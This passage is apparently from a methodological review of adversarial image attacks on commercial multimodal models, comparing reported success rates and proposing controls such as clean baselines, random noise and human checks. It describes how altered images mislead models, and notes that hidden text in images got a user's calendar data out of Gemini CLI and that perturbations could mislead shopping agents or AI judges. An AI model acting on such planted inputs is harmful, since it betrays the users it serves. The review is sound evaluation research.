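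However, the older attacks fell by almost the same amount. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack each lost 10.1 points, falling from 63.8% to 53.7% and from 69.0% to 58.9%. Jia and colleagues took the settings specific to each attack from its original paper, so tuning on the 100 pairs can't explain these losses. More likely, those pairs were easier for every attack, or the commercial models changed between the tests.

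IAU-FOA's lead over MPCAttack barely changed, from 16.5 points to 16.1. The small test overstated how often the attacks work but gave a good estimate of the gap between them.

Other studies also found lower success rates in larger tests. When Li and colleagues increased their test from 100 pairs to 1,000, M-Attack's success rate fell on all three models. M-Attack-v2's success rate fell on all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested at both sizes. The larger tests are a better guide to absolute success rates.

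Repeating a test on the same pairs can also change the success rate. Zhao and colleagues report 60%, 68% and 69% for M-Attack-v2 on GPT-6 Astra at the same stated settings, in addition to the 18-point gap between two of their GPT-6 Luna results. Since the pairs were the same, likely causes include the attack's random crops and the models' variation from one answer to the next. Researchers could measure both by running the whole test several times.

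### Results that don't agree

Some results differ too much for these factors to explain. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports that M-Attack succeeded on 9% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the same attack, Jia and colleagues report 42.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the two studies differ even on which model is easier to mislead.

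The first study's looser threshold of 0.3 could explain part of the gap on Gemini, but it makes the gap on Claude harder to explain, since a looser threshold should raise the success rate. Sampling error isn't enough to explain the Claude gap either, because the 95% interval around the 9% runs only from 4.8 to 16.2%. A difference in surrogates is a plausible cause, given how much their patch size mattered on Claude 3.7. The companies may also have changed the models. Zhao and colleagues warn that providers' updates to commercial models can shift success rates, so a result needs a test date and, where the company offers one, an exact model version.

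Comparisons within one paper can be uneven too. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, M-Attack used three surrogates, M-Attack-v2 used four, and their own PRAF-Attack used five. Li and colleagues compared their three-surrogate attack with a version of AttackVLM that used one. Jia and colleagues' comparison was more even, but attacks run for the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. In its standard form, M-Attack-v2 processes ten crops per step, while M-Attack processes one. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-v2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500, but by then M-Attack-v2 has processed 1,000 crops and M-Attack only 500.

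An unequal budget doesn't always favour the new method. In Li and colleagues' test, AdvDiffVLM typically changed colour values by about 24 steps, compared with a maximum of 16 for the other attacks, but it succeeded on no more than 2% of images.

The 25-word limit in Jia and colleagues' single prompt also forces a model to leave things out, so it might mention the cake and omit the castle. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* tried different captioning prompts, and the results stayed close to the human evaluation. This is reassuring about captions, but a model whose caption was wrong might still correctly answer a direct question such as "Is there a castle in this picture?"

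The small source pictures also limit how far the success rates can be trusted, because they avoid most resizing. The subject of the pictures seems to matter less. Zhao and colleagues also tested M-Attack-v2 on chest X-rays and aerial photographs. It succeeded on 97% of the X-rays and 93% of the aerial photographs with GPT-4o, and on 83% and 73% with Claude 3.7.

Most of these tests also use the companies' developer interfaces, whereas a consumer app may add its own instructions to the model or process uploads differently. Li and colleagues include screenshots of altered images misleading GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 in a chat interface. These show that the attacks can work there, but a few chosen screenshots can't establish how often they do.

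### The controls a test needs

The simplest control is to run the same test on the unaltered images. In *Attack Bard*, the code and results released with their study, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) list an attack success rate against Bard of 0% on unaltered images and 22% with their stronger attack. Without the 0% baseline, a reader couldn't tell how many of the errors Bard would have made anyway.

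When the attacker wants a particular wrong description, this control shows how often two unrelated pictures match by luck. Zhao and colleagues' results for AttackVLM at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget give a rough idea, since that attack barely works. The models' descriptions still matched at least one keyword for 12 to 14% of images, but the similarity judge counted at most 2% as successes. If luck produces matches at rate $c$ and the measured success rate is $s$, the share of the remaining images on which the attack made the difference is roughly

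$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

With $s = 82\%$ and $c = 13\%$, the corrected rate is 79%. The correction would be tiny for IAU-FOA. COA, an older attack with the same budget, succeeded on about 0.1% of the same pairs, so chance matches can't account for much of IAU-FOA's 75.0% success rate.

A second control is random noise of the same size, which separates the effect of the calculated pattern from that of damaging the picture. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports this comparison for automated systems that score images. Random noise moved one system's average score by 1.9 points, while an attack moved it by 1.7. On another system, noise moved the score by 0.2 points and the attack by 2.9, so only the second result is evidence that the attack's pattern mattered.

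The size of an attack can mean its maximum change or its typical change. Noise that moves every colour value up or down by 16 steps has the same maximum as a standard attack, but its typical change is also 16 steps, compared with about 11 for M-Attack-v2. Shuffling M-Attack-v2's own changes to random positions would match both measures exactly and destroy the pattern.

Researchers should also ask people what they see in the altered pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), 727 of the 2,629 images that fooled a classifier were invalid because the attack had hidden the labelled object or added signs of a different one. Those were tiny photographs, which are easier to spoil, but some recent perturbations also contain faint outlines of the target. If people can also make out a child in an altered picture of a castle, a model that mentions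 one is not entirely wrong.

Finally, a study should count rejections and vague answers separately from correct ones, for the reason Bing Chat's results showed. An attack could succeed on 30% of images against each of two systems, even if the first system described the other 70% correctly and the second described only 10% correctly and rejected the rest or answered vaguely.

### Does a wrong caption matter?

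The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* reported that the researchers behind the Bard study had warned that criminals could exploit such weaknesses to produce harmful content, but that their paper did not detail how. Most later tests also check only the caption a model gives an image, so they don't show how this could be done either.

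One reason to take the captions seriously is that they show how the model interpreted the image, and any later decision that relies on the image starts from that interpretation. The attack also takes little compute. A version of M-Attack-v2 with two crops per step took about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* describes one possible use, manipulating public leaderboards that rely on AI judges. The attacker would only have to shift a score, a smaller change than replacing a whole description.

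The argument against treating adversarial images as a practical threat is that attackers usually have easier methods. To make a model report a child eating cake, they can upload a photograph of that scene. They can also make an AI agent misbehave by putting written instructions in a picture, and hidden text of that kind was enough to get a user's calendar data out of Gemini CLI.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) also raises doubts, pointing out that adversarial images typically fool a system only when fed to it directly, and that most stop working after resizing, blurring or rotation. The second doubt is now much weaker, since most of IAU-FOA's successful images still worked after compression and filtering. The first still applies to the tests described here, which upload the altered file itself rather than a photograph of a printed copy.

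The argument about easier methods is convincing when nobody looks at the picture or nobody would object to what it shows. A perturbation has an advantage when the picture must look normal to a person but mislead a machine. For example, shoppers would notice instructions written across a seller's product photo, but changes they can't see could still mislead a shopping agent. This is a much narrower set of cases than "any image sent to a commercial model".

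The published averages could understate or overstate a particular attacker's chances of success. An attacker could do better than the average by choosing an easy pair of pictures instead of a random one, or by making several versions. But one who needs an exact result, such as a particular brand, would do worse, since the models' descriptions often miss some details of the target.

A more useful test would measure how often the attacker gets the outcome they want, such as a shopping agent buying the wrong product. It could also compare the perturbation with easier tricks, such as small printed text, and record how often people notice each one.
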